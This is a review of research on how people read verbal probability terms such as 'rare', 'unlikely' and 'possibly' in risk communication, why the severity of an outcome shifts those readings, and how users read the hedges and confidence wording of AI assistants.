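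That may go slightly too far, since the pooled averages for "uncommon" and "rare" do differ (17.6% and 10.0%). But the averages differ by less than a factor of two, while the official ranges for those words differ by a factor of ten. A patient who learns that one side effect is uncommon and another very rare can't tell that the first may be a hundred times as frequent as the second.

Regulators could change the definitions to match how people interpret the words. Knapp and colleagues suggested that "very common" might suit side effects that affect more than half of patients, and "common" those that affect 10% to 50%, though they wanted more research first. But this approach leaves no suitable words for the rarest side effects. If "rare" officially meant about 10%, regulators would need separate terms for 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and people already interpret the available candidates as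 several percent.

People are more accurate when they translate numbers into words than words into numbers. Cheung, Wee and colleagues (2010), in *Risk communication in clinical trials*, asked 240 cancer and arthritis patients in Singapore which of the five official terms best described various frequencies. For 1 in 4,000, which is officially "rare", 34% chose "uncommon" and 24% chose "rare". For 1 in 200, officially "uncommon", 45% chose "common" and 29% chose "uncommon". The most popular answer was one category too high in both cases. Each category covers roughly a factor of ten, so this error is much smaller than reading "rare" as 10%.

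However, the patients had help that someone reading "rare" alone in a sentence would not have. They could see from the list of five terms that "rare" was near the bottom, and they had just read a card that gave the risks of an imaginary trial drug in words, percentages and frequencies.

### How much of the overestimate comes from the question

Part of the overestimate may come from the answer scale. One set of vignettes in *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* gave risks as low as 0.1% and 0.01%, but participants could answer only in whole percentages. A participant who understood 0.01% correctly had to answer 0% or 1%, and 1% would count as a hundredfold overestimate.

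This can't explain the whole effect. Knapp and colleagues report that in their earlier studies, telling people they could answer below 1% made no significant difference. Webster and colleagues avoided the problem by asking how many people out of 10,000 would have the side effect. For mild side effects, 62% to 77% of participants, depending on the phrase, still put the low phrases between 11 and 1,000 in 10,000, or roughly 0.1% to 10%. That entire range is too high for "rare" and "very rare".

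Averages exaggerate the typical error, though. If nine people read "rare" as 0.1% and a tenth reads it as 50%, the average is 5.1%, even though nine of the ten were right. Readings of very small risks are skewed this way because an answer can be far too high but only slightly too low.

The vaccine survey also covered myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, with a published risk of about 12 in a million. Among people who read that it was "rare", the median estimate was 2%, more than 1,600 times the published risk but far below the averages of 10% and 18% in the drug studies. At least a quarter answered 0.1% or less, which is within or below the European definition of "rare", and another quarter answered 15% or more. This suggests that most patients overestimate the risk by less than the averages imply, while a large minority greatly overestimate it.

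People may also tend to read a forecast given in words as closer to 50% than the forecaster intended, as they did in two studies that Wallsten and Budescu cite. This would raise the reading when the intended probability is small.

### Severe and rare at the same time

Avalanche forecasts show both the base-rate effect and the overestimate. Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, surveyed hillgoers who use the Scottish forecasts and 19 of the 24 professionals who write them. They asked some of the users and all of the surveyed professionals how many slopes out of 100 would avalanche if triggering was "likely". The users answered 50 on average and the professionals 48, though one professional answered 8. In health studies, people read "likely" as about 72% on average.

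Part of that difference comes from the form of the question, because people gave lower answers when they counted slopes than when they gave percentages. Users' average reading across all forms of the question was 59%. Ebert and colleagues also suggest that the low base rate of avalanches lowers the reading. It is still far too high, given the estimate they cite that the chance of triggering an avalanche is at most 10% at the danger level for which the official scale uses "likely".

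For grave and rare events, severity should raise the reading while rarity lowers it. The survey of 1,003 English adults gives limited evidence on both effects. Participants estimated how many people in 10,000 would have a side effect, and for every phrase they gave lower numbers for seizures and difficulty breathing than for headaches and nausea. Webster and colleagues think this is because people can more easily recall having a headache than a seizure, so headaches seem more probable. Their explanation amounts to a base-rate effect in which people estimate the base rate from memory.

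The same participants also rated how likely they were to get either dizziness or kidney failure from a new drug, this time with the official frequency beside each word, as in "rare (up to 1 in 1,000)". In a companion paper on the survey, Webster, Weinman and Rubin (2017) report that the lower answers for severe side effects disappeared. For four of the five words, there was no reliable difference between dizziness and kidney failure. For "rare", people expected kidney failure more than dizziness, with 44% rating kidney failure "very unlikely", compared with 55% for dizziness.

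One would expect this if the printed frequency cancelled the effect of rarity but not that of severity. The evidence is thin because the difference appeared for one word in five, participants rated their own chances on a five-point scale, and the side effects differed from those in the other question.

For neutral and strong words, we can predict fairly confidently that readers will assign a lower probability to a "chance" of something grave and rare than to a "chance" of something mild and common, because the 21-point gap between the ankle and the flu shot is several times the size of any known severity effect. The same prediction should hold for "possible" and "likely".

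With "unlikely" and "rare", both effects are weak, so their combined result is harder to predict. Severe side effects got lower readings in both the English survey and the pooled drug studies, and the Boston hurricane result was in the same direction, although nobody matched those events for frequency. Wallsten and Budescu mention another study in which cancer patients responded similarly to a phrase whether it described death or illness from a blood transfusion. That could be because the two effects cancelled out or because neither was present.

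The level of a reading is easier to predict than whether severity will raise or lower it. If an assistant tells many patients that facial swelling is "unlikely" and someone asks them for a percentage, their average answer will probably be between 10% and 20%. Changing the swelling to a fatal reaction might move that average a few points in either direction. If the true risk is 0.2%, even an average of 5% would be 25 times the true risk.

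## Why does severity change the reading, and is the change a mistake?

Two explanations have good evidence. Readers may suspect that the speaker is softening bad news, and raise their estimate of the probability to correct for it. Or they may choose a number towards the top of a vague word's range because guessing too low would be worse for them than guessing too high. Each explanation fits poorly with at least one experiment, so severity may well affect readers in more than one way. Whether the shift is a mistake depends on what the reader is trying to estimate.

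None of these experiments used an AI assistant, so applying either explanation to AI assistants is an inference. A reader who underestimates the risk bears the consequences whether a person or an AI wrote the sentence, but correcting for tact makes sense only if the reader thinks the assistant might be tactful.

### News that calls for tact

In sociology and linguistics, "face" is a person's public self-esteem. Criticism, demands and bad news threaten it, so speakers soften them, sometimes with a hedge. Someone who says "you'll possibly have to drive me to the airport" is softening a request, not making a forecast. Face management means using a hedge to soften bad news or avoid blame rather than to state a chance. Bonnefon and Villejoubert cite a study of American English in which speakers used 39% of their probability terms this way.

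Their explanation of the severity effect builds on this habit. A patient who hears that they will "possibly" go deaf may think the doctor is being tactful and privately believes deafness is quite likely. Worse news gives a doctor more reason to be tactful, so more patients will interpret the word that way. The average probability patients infer therefore rises with severity, even though those who take the word literally interpret it the same way as before.

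The idea came from an experiment on rudeness. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2005), in *Communicating Likelihood and Managing Face*, gave 112 students in Leeds neutral sentences, such as a forecast of snow in Scotland, and criticisms or demands, such as "You have possibly made a big mistake". The probability that best fitted "possibly" averaged 58% in the neutral sentences and 70% in the criticisms and demands, and for "probably" it averaged 67% and 80%. But the sentences differed in more than rudeness. People who tell you that you have made a mistake usually have some evidence for it, and that alone could raise the figures.

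Bonnefon and Villejoubert's 2006 experiment with deafness and insomnia is a closer test because it held frequency constant. Each participant imagined hearing from the family doctor that they would "possibly" get each condition soon, and rated how well every probability from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought. They then said whether the doctor had used the word because he wasn't sure or because he wanted to be tactful. Bonnefon and Villejoubert excluded 16 people who didn't say which condition was worse news and 131 who chose insomnia, leaving 810 participants.

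For deafness, 60% of participants thought that the doctor was being tactful, compared with 17.4% for insomnia. The best-fitting probability depended mostly on that judgement:

| Condition | Doctor was unsure | Doctor was tactful | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | 57% (669 people) | 71% (141 people) | 59% |
| Deafness | 55% (324 people) | 74% (486 people) | 67% |

Weighting each group by its size gives the overall averages:

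insomnia = (669 × 57 + 141 × 71) / 810 = 59.4

deafness = (324 × 55 + 486 × 74) / 810 = 66.4

The deafness figure is slightly below the published 67% because the group averages are rounded. If 60% of people had also interpreted the sentence about insomnia as tactful, and nothing else had changed, the insomnia average would have been 0.4 × 57 + 0.6 × 71, or 65.4. The different mix of interpretations therefore accounts for 6 of the 7 points between the two conditions.

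The 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure both times showed no severity effect. Their averages were 57% for insomnia and 56% for deafness, and the data are consistent with an effect of at most about one percentage point.

We can also work out from the published counts that 374 people, or 46% of the sample, took the hedge as uncertainty when it was about insomnia but as tact when it was about deafness. They must have averaged about 57% for insomnia, the same as the 295, so they weren't simply people who give high numbers. If their estimates for deafness matched those of everyone else who heard tact, they shifted by about 17 points between the two conditions. The 8-point severity effect would then be a large shift in nearly half of the readers and almost none in most of the others.

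One weakness is that participants gave their numbers before explaining the doctor's motive. Someone who has just put the chance of deafness at 90% can hardly say that the doctor was unsure, so participants may have called the doctor tactful to justify a high number that had some other cause. *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory* (Sirota and Juanchich, 2015) reports that later experiments found the same link between motive and number whichever question came first. That helps, but people who have just called a doctor tactful may also choose a number to match. A more convincing test would be to tell some participants, chosen at random, that the doctor never softens anything.

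The 131 people who thought insomnia was worse news than deafness could have provided another check. If tact drives the effect, they should have read "possibly" as a higher chance for insomnia than for deafness. Bonnefon and Villejoubert don't report these participants' answers.

Speakers may also hedge to protect themselves. In *The perceived functions of linguistic risk quantifiers and their effect on risk*, Juanchich, Sirota and Butler (2012) argue that an adviser who says "it is possible that you will lose your investment" may be stating a chance, breaking the news gently, or trying to avoid blame if the prediction is wrong. A client who suspects either of the last two motives has reason to think the adviser believes a loss is more likely than the words suggest.

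The correction for tact can carry over into what people conclude from a hedge. Pighin and Bonnefon (2011), in *Facework and uncertain reasoning in health communication*, gave 532 pregnant women short stories about a male patient. In the bad-news version, the doctor says that the patient will change therapy if his pain increases, and that an increase is "possible". The good-news version replaces the increase with a decrease. The women rated how sure they were that the patient would change therapy on a five-point scale, where 3 meant "possible" and 4 "probable". The average was 3.6 for bad news and 3.4 for good news. The difference is small, and the women may also have thought that pain is more likely to get worse than better.

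### Where the politeness account struggles

The politeness account depends on a speaker who might be sparing someone's feelings. Harris and Corner object that their own scenarios had no such speaker. An impersonal forecast about an imagined island isn't bad news for the person reading it, yet readers still took the forecast to mean a higher probability when the outcome was more severe.

Fear of blame doesn't easily support the account. A forecaster might understate a hazard to avoid being blamed for a false alarm, but the worse the hazard, the more blame there is for missing it. A reader who allowed for that would suspect exaggeration and lower their estimate of the probability.

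Clelland also found that participants considered it tactful for the doctor to say that "a few people" suffer deafness, but this didn't reliably raise their estimates. If believing that a doctor is tactful were enough to raise estimates, it should have done so here. But participants were estimating their own chance of deafness, not the doctor's opinion of it, so they may have noticed the tact without adjusting their estimates for it.

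Readers sometimes take softened language at face value. *Politeness and the communication of uncertainty when breaking bad news* describes an experiment by Holtgraves and Perdew in which people had to say that a friend was failing at university because of too much partying. They were more indirect when addressing the friend than when addressing someone else. Other participants then read the messages, and the more indirect a message was, the lower the probability they thought it conveyed, although readers who recognized the indirectness as tact should have raised their estimates to allow for it.

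### Do speakers really understate bad news?

If speakers do soften the chance, then a reader who raises the number is repairing the message. Sirota and Juanchich tested this with 132 Americans in the role of the speaker. Each had to tell a friend about a 50% chance that the friend's second-hand car would break down, and about a 50% chance that the friend's shares would lose value. They picked one of seven phrases, from "a very small probability" to "quite probable", and then gave their reason for picking it. In 41.6% of cases the reason was tact or caution. Adding the two scenarios together gives:

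| Speaker's aim | Answers | Phrase too weak | "Evenly probable" | Phrase too strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To inform | 136 | 10% | 56% | 35% |
| To be tactful | 69 | 39% | 29% | 32% |
| To be cautious | 41 | 44% | 20% | 37% |

Tactful and cautious speakers understated the chance about four times as often as speakers who only wanted to inform. But about a third of each group overstated it. Four people described a motive the researchers hadn't listed, which was to exaggerate so that the friend would take precautions.

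Sirota and Juanchich also asked each participant what number they attached to each phrase. By that measure, tactful speakers conveyed about 7 points less than informative ones, and cautious speakers about 12 points less. But the informative speakers averaged 57%, which was above the 50% they were supposed to convey. The tactful speakers averaged about 50% and the cautious ones about 46%. A listener who added 10 points to allow for tact would therefore have been less accurate than one who added nothing.

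Patients in the deafness study made larger adjustments, with readings 14 to 19 points higher when they thought the doctor was being tactful. Readers seem to overcorrect, although the two studies can't be compared exactly because one used doctors saying "possibly" and the other used friends and a list of phrases. Readers also misjudge motives. Sirota and Juanchich's speakers mainly wanted to inform, but the readers studied by Juanchich and colleagues mainly thought speakers were protecting themselves, though those readers were judging experts, who may have more reputation to protect.

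People who can choose their own words may rarely use hedges for tact. Clelland and Haigh (2023), in *Politeness and the communication of uncertainty when breaking bad news*, asked people without medical jobs to write a letter as a specialist who had diagnosed a life-altering disease such as multiple sclerosis. Some wrote to the patient and others to the patient's family doctor, and the diagnosis was either certain or uncertain. In 200 letters, coders counted the hedges and the phrases that signal bad news, such as "unfortunately" or "I'm sorry".

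The letters to patients contained almost three times as many apologetic phrases as the letters to doctors (1.24 against 0.43), but the number of hedges didn't differ reliably (p = .08). The number of hedges depended on how sure the writer was supposed to be, with 5.6 per letter for an uncertain diagnosis and 3.0 for a certain one. Clelland and Haigh planned the sample to detect medium-sized effects, so tact may still add an occasional hedge. But if these writers are typical, a patient who reads "possibly" in a specialist's letter should usually take it literally, because tact shows up more in apologetic phrases such as "unfortunately".

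This evidence is about how people write, so it can't refute an account of how people read. Patients may well take a hedge as tact when it isn't meant that way. If so, the politeness account correctly explains the severity effect, and the effect is a mistake.

### When guessing too low costs more

Readers might also raise their estimate because they would rather guess too high than too low. *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights* (Weber, 1994) uses the example of a "slight chance" of skin cancer. A patient who guesses too low may skip check-ups and die, while one who guesses too high has some unnecessary check-ups and is then relieved to find that the danger was smaller. This is an asymmetric loss, meaning that an error in one direction does more harm than an error in the other.

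We can work out how far such a reader should move. Suppose that each percentage point by which the guess is too low costs c_under, and each point by which it is too high costs c_over. Let F be the probability that the right figure lies below the guess. If the reader raises the guess slightly, the expected saving per point is (1 − F) × c_under and the expected extra cost is F × c_over. Raising the guess pays until the two are equal:

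(1 − F) × c_under = F × c_over

F = c_under / (c_under + c_over)

The best guess is therefore a quantile, the point that has this share of the possible values below it. If "unlikely" could mean anything from 5% to 35%, with every value equally probable, the guess is 5 + 30 × F. The last column of the table repeats the sum for a more precise word that covers only 15% to 25%:

| Cost of too low : cost of too high | F | Best guess, range 5–35% | Best guess, range 15–25% |
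|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 4 | 0.2 | 11% | 17% |
| 1 : 1 | 0.5 | 20% | 20% |
| 1.5 : 1 | 0.6 | 23% | 21% |
| 4 : 1 | 0.8 | 29% | 23% |
| 99 : 1 | 0.99 | 34.7% | 24.9% |

If guessing too low and guessing too high are equally bad, the reader should say 20%. If guessing too low is four times as bad, the reader should say 29%. A modest imbalance, between 1.5 to 1 and about 3.3 to 1, is enough to produce a severity effect of 3 to 8 points. For a fatal disease the true imbalance would surely be larger, so readers seem to respond to it much less than the rule would allow. The shift also can't take readers outside the range of probabilities the word covers, so a vaguer word allows a larger shift.

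Severity doesn't always push the best guess upwards. Someone whose blood pressure is dangerously high may be harmed more by refusing a tablet than by taking one that makes their face swell. For that patient, overestimating the chance of swelling is the worse error, so the first row of the table applies. Weber points out that the theory is testable because it predicts no shift when the two errors are equally bad and a downward shift when overestimating is worse.

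Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment by Birnbaum and Stegner that Weber describes. People saw several estimates of a used car's value and judged its true value on behalf of either the buyer or the seller. A buyer loses by guessing too high and a seller by guessing too low. The buyers' agents gave more weight to the low estimates and the sellers' agents to the high ones.

Weber illustrates the pattern with a vintage Volvo that a mechanic values at $2,300 and an uncle at $1,800. If the mechanic's opinion gets a weight of 0.7, the weighted average is $2,150. A buyer who lowers that figure by a quarter of the $500 gap between the estimates says $2,025, and a seller who raises it by the same amount says $2,275. Both believe they are answering a question of fact, and neither has anyone's feelings to protect.

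Severity can also change an estimate when there is no hedge to interpret. In *Estimating the probability of negative events*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) showed people the probability in a visual display and asked how likely the event was. People gave higher estimates for a very bad event than for a neutral one when someone could do something about it. Politeness can't explain this result, because no speaker had worded the probability. An asymmetric loss would explain why control matters, because a low estimate can stop people from taking precautions. If nobody can do anything, errors in either direction are about equally harmful.

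However, the 295 people in the deafness study don't fit this explanation. They thought the doctor was really unsure, so they took "possibly" as a vague statement of chance, and they had all said that deafness was the worse news. If the explanation were right, they should have guessed higher to be safe, but they didn't. They may have seen no way to prevent deafness, and so nothing to gain from a higher guess, but nobody asked them about this.

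In most of these studies, a wrong answer also seems unlikely to have had consequences for anyone, because participants were filling in a questionnaire about an imaginary doctor or island. The theory therefore holds only if people bring a habit from real life, where wrong answers do have consequences.

The theory may also be able to explain any result. Weber cites a study by Cohen and Wallsten in which people also gave higher readings for more attractive outcomes, and suggests that pessimism is harmful there because hope can help bring about a good outcome. That may be so, but one could just as easily say that false hope is harmful and predict the opposite. Unless researchers measure how harmful each error is before they look at the readings, they can always find a difference in harm that fits. Cohen and Wallsten's result counts against tact as the whole explanation, because good news doesn't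 need softening.

### Attention and fear

A simpler explanation, and the oldest, is what Weber and Hilton called a "worry effect" in 1990. They suggested that severe events draw attention to the higher probabilities a phrase could cover. A reader might take "slight chance" to mean anything from 2% to 20%. They settle somewhere in the middle if the phrase describes a cold, but keep thinking about the 20% if it describes cancer.

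The attention explanation is close to how Weber thinks an asymmetric loss works. Readers start from the probability the word usually conveys, imagine higher and lower ones, and spend longer on the higher ones because they fear the consequences of underestimating. The two explanations make different predictions only when overestimating would do more harm. A worried patient who badly needs a drug should still read its side effects as more likely if attention is the cause, but as less likely if readers are weighing the harms of each error. None of the severity experiments described so far made that comparison.

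Ease of recall is a poor explanation for consistently higher readings of grave outcomes, because it could also explain lower ones. Bad outcomes are vivid, so they may come to mind more easily, and people may mistake that ease for a high probability. But Webster and colleagues used ease of recall to explain why estimates were lower for seizures than for headaches.

Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, proposed a bolder version of the emotional account, in which having a stake in an uncertain outcome makes people tense or excited, and they mistake this arousal for a sign that the outcome is likely. This would raise estimates of good and bad outcomes alike, which would fit Cohen and Wallsten's finding. But arousal is the weakest of the explanations, because de Molière and Harris (2016), in *Conceptual and direct replications fail to support the stake-likelihood hypothesis*,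 could not reproduce the earlier results, and their meta-analysis favoured no effect.

Fear can change what people do without changing how they read a hedge. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, argue that strong emotion makes people neglect probability and exaggerate the benefits of precautions. A frightened patient might read "unlikely" as 15%, just as a calm one does, and still throw the tablets away. An experimenter who looked only at the patient's decision could wrongly conclude that severity had changed how the patient read the word.

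### Speakers who choose stronger words

Speakers also have a reason not to understate a grave risk, because they may be held responsible if they do. *Verbal Expressions of Probability in Informed Consent Litigation* (Merz, Druzdzel and Mazur, 1991) reviewed more than 450 court opinions from all 50 American states over 40 years, in disputes about what a doctor should have told a patient before treatment. Physicians who testified about the risks tended to choose stronger words when the consequences were worse.

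The students who played forecasters for Patt and Schrag did the same when they described a hurricane. Under politeness theory, we would instead expect people to use the mildest words for the worst news. The setting may explain the difference. A friend wants to protect a relationship, while a forecaster or a doctor giving evidence is more afraid of having played down a disaster. Court cases are also unusual because the harm has often already happened and witnesses may be supporting one side.

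Patt and Schrag thought readers discount speakers' tendency to use higher-probability words for severe outcomes, but when experimenters hold frequency constant, readings tend to go up with severity. The speaker's inflation and the reader's then add together. Suppose a doctor thinks a reaction has a 5% chance. For a rash, the doctor would say "very unlikely", which a patient might read as 10%. For a dangerous reaction, the doctor says "unlikely", which would normally suggest 20%, and the patient adds another 5 points because it is dangerous. The patient ends up at 25% instead of 10%, with 10 points of the increase coming from the doctor's wording and 5 from the patient's adjustment for severity.

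### Is "misreading" the right word?

A reader who sees "unlikely" may be trying to work out what number the speaker meant, how large the risk really is, or what figure is safe to plan for. The three answers can differ without the reader being confused. For example, a patient might think the doctor meant 10%, put their own risk at 15% because they have reacted to similar drugs before, and prepare as if it were 30%.

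Experimenters have asked different questions too:

| Experiment | What people had to estimate | Higher for the worse outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Weber and Hilton | The number the doctor had in mind | Yes, except for life-threatening conditions |
| Bonnefon and Villejoubert | The probability in the doctor's mind | Yes |
| Pighin and Bonnefon | How certain a conclusion was | Slightly, for bad news against good |
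| Clelland | Their own chance of the side effect | Not reliably |
| Harris and colleagues | The chance of the event in a display | Yes, if someone could influence it |

Harris and Corner, like the researchers in the first two rows, studied how people interpret the phrase. None of these researchers asked for a figure that would be safe to plan around, but people may give one anyway, as the car buyers' agents seem to have done when asked for the true value.

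If the question is what the speaker meant, the right answer is the probability the speaker intended. But the doctor in Bonnefon and Villejoubert's study was imaginary and had no number in mind. The higher reading for deafness shows that severity changed the interpretation, but it doesn't show which interpretation was wrong. If real doctors do understate the chance of deafness to be kind, 67% could be the better reading. Bonnefon and Villejoubert call the effect a bias and attribute it to a misconception, which goes further than their data. To find an error, an experimenter needs a speaker whose intended probability is known and a reader who has to estimate it.

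The evidence on speakers suggests that the upward correction is often wrong. In Sirota and Juanchich's study, the tactful speakers conveyed about the right chance on average, and in Clelland and Haigh's, the writers expressed tact through apologies. The physicians in Merz and colleagues' court cases erred towards stronger words. If these groups are typical, readers who raise their estimate of the chance because the outcome is severe more often move away from what the speaker meant than towards it.

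The opposite mistake, taking a hedge too literally, can be just as serious. Bonnefon and Villejoubert describe an employee who is certain that the boss has made an error but says only that there is "possibly" a mistake. A boss who takes "possibly" at face value underestimates the chance of an error and sees no need to check.

A patient asked for the true risk may reasonably give a different number from the doctor's if they know something the doctor doesn't. Severity alone doesn't justify a different number, because being more dangerous doesn't make a reaction more frequent.

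Severity should affect the answer only when the reader is choosing a safe planning figure. A reader who must settle on one number, and who will suffer more if it is too low than if it is too high, is right to say 29% instead of 20% as a precaution, and it would be unfair to call that a misreading.

The change becomes a mistake if the reader then uses the figure as a probability. Suppose a reaction would cost a patient $1,000 and a precaution that prevents it costs $250. At a probability of 20%, the expected loss is $200, so the precaution isn't worth buying. A patient who raises the probability to 29% because the reaction is severe expects to lose $290 and buys the precaution. But the $1,000 already accounts for how bad the reaction would be, so the patient has counted the severity twice.

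## Do people read hedges the same way when an AI assistant writes them?

People probably read an AI assistant's hedges much as they read a person's, at least to some extent, but no published experiment appears to have tested whether the severity of an outcome changes how they read them. Researchers have instead measured how sure an AI sounds to its users and how much they trust it.

Any claim that the severity effect also applies to an AI assistant's hedges therefore rests on the effect's proposed causes. Asymmetric loss should apply whoever wrote the sentence, but readers may not suspect an AI of hedging out of tact. Ulmer and colleagues suggest that users may intuitively assume a language model has a human speaker's motives, but the little available evidence suggests that people look for hidden meaning less often in an AI's words than in a person's.

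### How sure an AI sounds

Users tend to overestimate how reliable a chatbot's answers are. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with 301 people in the United States. Participants read questions with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The first 122 participants, who saw the models' ordinary explanations, overestimated how accurate the models were.

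The team compared readers' estimates with the models' own probabilities. A language model answering a multiple-choice question assigns a probability to each letter. For the trivia questions, the team asked the model whether its answer was true and took the probability it gave to "true". These figures are the nearest thing the models have to an intended probability, and users don't normally see them. In the team's made-up example, the model's figure is 46% and the reader's is 95%. In the actual results, the models' figures separated right answers from wrong ones better than the readers' estimates did.

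The other 179 participants saw explanations in three degrees of confidence and three lengths. Their estimates followed the wording, so people evidently notice hedges in an AI's answers. But their estimates also rose with the length of the explanation, even when the extra text made the answer no more accurate. Readers judged the answers' accuracy better when the wording matched the model's own probability, so that a doubtful opening went with a low-probability answer.

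The choice of questions may have exaggerated the overestimate. The team picked questions that covered the models' levels of confidence roughly evenly, including many hard ones, and the models got only 50% to 63% of the full set right. Someone who expected a chatbot to be right 80% of the time, which may be accurate for everyday questions, would have seemed to overestimate the models here. All three models are also much less capable than current ones.

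Steyvers and colleagues asked whether the answer was right, which isn't quite the same as asking what the hedge meant. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, came closer to what this report calls a reading by asking people how likely the AI seemed to think its answer was correct. They chose 80 answers in each of seven languages, which GPT-5 mini had worded with varying degrees of confidence. Between seven and ten native speakers per language gave a lower and an upper bound on that likelihood for each answer, making about 5,000 judgements in all.

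The average bounds were 39% and 61% in English (an interval of 23 percentage points), 47% and 69% in Italian, and 34% and 60% in Japanese. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher numbers than the others to the least certain expressions, and Japanese speakers gave lower numbers to the most certain ones. These differences could reflect how speakers of those languages interpret hedges, but the model produced different phrases in each language, so the phrases may have differed in strength.

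To catch careless answers, the team used attention checks and dropped anyone who answered above 60% for a low-certainty expression or below 40% for a high-certainty one. All 40 English, French, German and Italian speakers passed. Someone who dismissed an AI's hedges as a habit of speech might well have failed, so the passes are weak evidence that these readers took the hedges at face value. But the rule could also have removed people who understood hedges in an unusual way, and the team dropped six of the 30 Japanese, Chinese and Hindi speakers.

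In 2024, Kim, Liao and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, to study how users perceive and act on an AI's expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but". Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) review research on such interventions in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* and report that statements of uncertainty can make people rely less on AI when they shouldn't. They also report that the effects of several other measures, including persistent disclaimers and highlighting uncertain expressions, vary between tasks and users.

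Most of this evidence concerns answer hedges, which severity should affect differently. If a user asks whether two drugs are safe together and the assistant replies "I think so", a cautious user will read "I think" as a lower chance of being right than they would if the question were about a film. The same caution should make them read "a reaction is unlikely" as a higher probability, because that probability is of the harm itself. An experiment that mixed the two kinds of hedge could find no average effect even if severity had changed how every participant read them.

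### What a disclaimer changes

Chatbots commonly display a line such as "AI can make mistakes", which is in effect an answer hedge on every reply. Zhou and colleagues tested whether fuller information about the risks would work better. In a preregistered experiment, they randomly assigned 500 people to five groups. One group saw only the standard disclaimer. The other four read cards about the risks of language models. The cards were either general or specific to health, and either did or didn't explain how the models produce errors. Everyone then looked at the same five prepared conversations, on diabetes, depressive feelings, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating.

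People who had read the cards trusted AI less for health information than people who had seen only the disclaimer, by 0.45 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen only the disclaimer would report more trust about 62 times in 100. Cards specific to health lowered trust further. But the cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on AI. They changed people's preferences between a chatbot and a search engine for medical questions, while people still preferred the chatbot for emotional companionship.

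Among people who saw only the disclaimer, those with less understanding of language models trusted them more and felt surer about when to use them. The cards were associated with greater confidence among people who knew more about AI, and with less confidence among people who don't much enjoy analytical thinking. Every group saw at least the standard disclaimer, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the disclaimer alone has any effect.

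Less trust doesn't mean that people read "unlikely" differently, but it can change their estimate of the risk. Suppose a user thinks that the assistant's "unlikely" means 15%, and would put the risk at 40% if the assistant turned out not to know what it was talking about. A simple way to combine the two is

estimated risk = trust × reading + (1 − trust) × fallback

With 90% trust, the user's estimate is 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 40, or 17.5%. With 60% trust it is 25%, although the user reads the word as 15% both times. If people trust an AI less on serious subjects, an experimenter who asked them only about their own risk would see their estimates rise by several points and could mistake this for a severity effect.

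### Does a chatbot seem tactful?

No one seems to have published a study asking people whether a chatbot says "possibly" to be tactful, as Bonnefon and Villejoubert asked about a doctor. The closest evidence comes from a game with coloured shapes.

In *Capable but not cooperative?*, Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2024) told 40 people that ChatGPT was sending them messages to point out one of three objects, for instance a red square, a red circle and a green triangle. The sender could use only the messages "red", "green", "circle" and "triangle". In this example, "red" fits both red objects but more probably means the square, because a sender who meant the circle could have said "circle". Participants divided 100 points between the objects according to how likely they thought each was to be the one meant. Someone who took "red" literally would give each red object 50 points.

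The figures for human senders come from a related experiment, which the same three researchers describe in *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* (2025):

| Supposed sender | Average points for the intended object | Points above a literal reading | People who explained the inference correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 70.8 | 20.8 | 17 of 40 |
| ChatGPT | 60.4 | 10.4 | 11 of 40 |
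| Four-year-old child | 56.8 | 6.8 | 6 of 40 |

By this measure, people read half as much into ChatGPT's messages as into an adult's. This wasn't because they thought ChatGPT couldn't do the reasoning involved. When the researchers explained that reasoning afterwards and asked how likely ChatGPT was to manage it, the average answer was 4.05 out of 5. Most people who answered 5 had interpreted its messages more or less literally.

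Some participants may have missed the inference until someone explained it. Mayn and colleagues also suggest that people can believe a machine is capable of choosing the most helpful message without expecting it to, and that they may make less effort to work out what a machine meant. In a doctoral dissertation, Mayn concludes that people can take the same ambiguous words literally or non-literally, depending on how competent and cooperative the speaker seems.

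Suspecting tact takes a similar step. The reader has to notice that the speaker wrote "possibly" when "probably" was available, and ask why. From the averages that Bonnefon and Villejoubert found for readers who heard tact and readers who heard uncertainty, we can work out how much of the severity effect would survive if people took this step more or less often with an AI. Only the first row of this table describes real readers:

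| Readers who hear tact | Insomnia | Deafness | Average for insomnia | Average for deafness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As with the doctor | 17.4% | 60% | 59.4% | 66.4% | 7 points |
| Half as many | 8.7% | 30% | 58.2% | 60.7% | 2.5 points |
| None | 0% | 0% | 57% | 55% | −2 points |
| More, but only for deafness | 17.4% | 80% | 59.4% | 70.2% | 11 points |

If people suspected tact half as often, the gap would shrink by almost two-thirds and be hard to detect in a sample of ordinary size. If nobody suspected tact, the politeness account would predict essentially no effect. The −2 in the table arises because the groups contain different people. Those who heard uncertainty in both sentences gave nearly the same number for each condition.

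A game about shapes is a weak proxy for news about one's health because players have no emotional stake in the answer. The participants also had little experience with ChatGPT, averaging 2.1 on a five-point scale. People who now use an assistant every day may have quite different expectations of it.

In studies of marketing offers, Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2023, *Bad News?*) found that customers reacted better to a disappointing offer when it came from an AI agent rather than a human, but less warmly to a generous one. Customers inferred weaker selfish intentions behind the AI's disappointing offers and weaker benevolent intentions behind its generous ones. Since tact is a benevolent intention, this suggests that people are less likely to read an AI's hedges as tact.

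But Garvey and colleagues also found that people saw stronger intentions in an AI agent when it was more humanlike. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) notes in its research summary that people draw different implications from an AI's words depending on whether they see it as autonomous or as a tool. An assistant with a first name and a sympathetic voice might therefore produce a larger severity effect than a search box displaying the same sentence.

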